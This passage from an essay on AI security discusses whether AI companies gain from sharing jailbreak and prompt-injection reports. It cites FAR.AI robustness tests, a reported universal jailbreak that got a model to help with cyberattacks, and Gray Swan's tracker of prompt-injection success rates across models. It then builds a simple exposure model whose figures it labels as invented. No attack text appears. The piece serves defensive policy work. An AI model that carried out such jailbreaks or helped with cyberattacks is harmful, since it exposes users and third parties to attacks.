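Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be especially effective against the most robust models but would have cost too much to run at this scale. Less than a week after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. An attacker with enough time can evidently beat a system that passes the FAR.AI test.

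A newer test of a different weakness, prompt injection, suggests that companies can catch up. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares current models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. At the other extreme, attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. An earlier Gemini model had been the easiest to break in Gray Swan's contest. Google's progress could have come from shared attacks, its own testing or better models in general, and the tracker doesn't show which. Because it measures prompt injection, it also doesn't show whether Google has fixed the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found.

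### What one shared report might be worth

A rough calculation can show when sharing ought to help. Suppose company A reports an attack to company B. Write $T$ for the chance that the attack works on B's system, $b$ for the share of its variants that B's fix blocks, and $D$ for the number of days by which the report speeds up the fix. The exposure that B avoids is then

$$E=T\times b\times D.$$

The result is in days of full exposure to the attack and its variants. All the figures in the table are invented.

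| Situation | Chance of transfer ($T$) | Variants blocked ($b$) | Days saved ($D$) | Exposure avoided ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's system is weakly defended | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 15 days |
| B's system is strongly defended | 0.02 | 0.5 | 50 | half a day |
| B's fix blocks little more than the exact wording | 0.6 | 0.05 | 50 | 1.5 days |
| B would soon have noticed the attack anyway | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 days |

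The same report benefits the weakly defended company 30 times as much as the strongly defended one. The other two rows show that the benefit can disappear even when the attack transfers well. If B never acts on the report, $D$ is zero and so is the benefit. This may be the most important case in practice, because the FAR.AI attacks used techniques that any company could already have looked up.

The estimate assumes that attackers already know the attack. If there is only a 30% chance that they know it or would find it themselves, the benefit to the weakly defended company falls from 15 days to 4.5.

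Sharing could also leak the attack. If it adds a 5% chance that the attack reaches people who would not otherwise have had it, and B needs 10 days to fix its system, B's exposure would rise by an average of $0.05\times0.6\times10$, or 0.3 days, which is small compared with 4.5. But a company outside the channel would not receive the report. If its system is equally vulnerable and stays so for 100 days, its exposure would rise by an average of $0.05\times0.6\times100$, or 3 days, and it would gain nothing in return. Members of an exchange can therefore benefit while outsiders bear much of the risk, which is a good reason to include companies such as SpaceXAI or at least to warn them.

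Companies could replace some of these invented figures with measurements. B could run each reported attack on its system when the report arrives, and estimate $T$ after enough reports. It could estimate $b$ by testing new variants after the fix. $D$ would be harder to measure, because nobody knows when B would have found the attack without the report. Comparing how quickly companies inside and outside the exchange fix the same attack would give some idea of $D$, although those companies differ in other ways too. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish how long each company takes to make repairs. The Forum's members could publish combined figures for $T$ and $b$ now, without naming a company or describing an attack.
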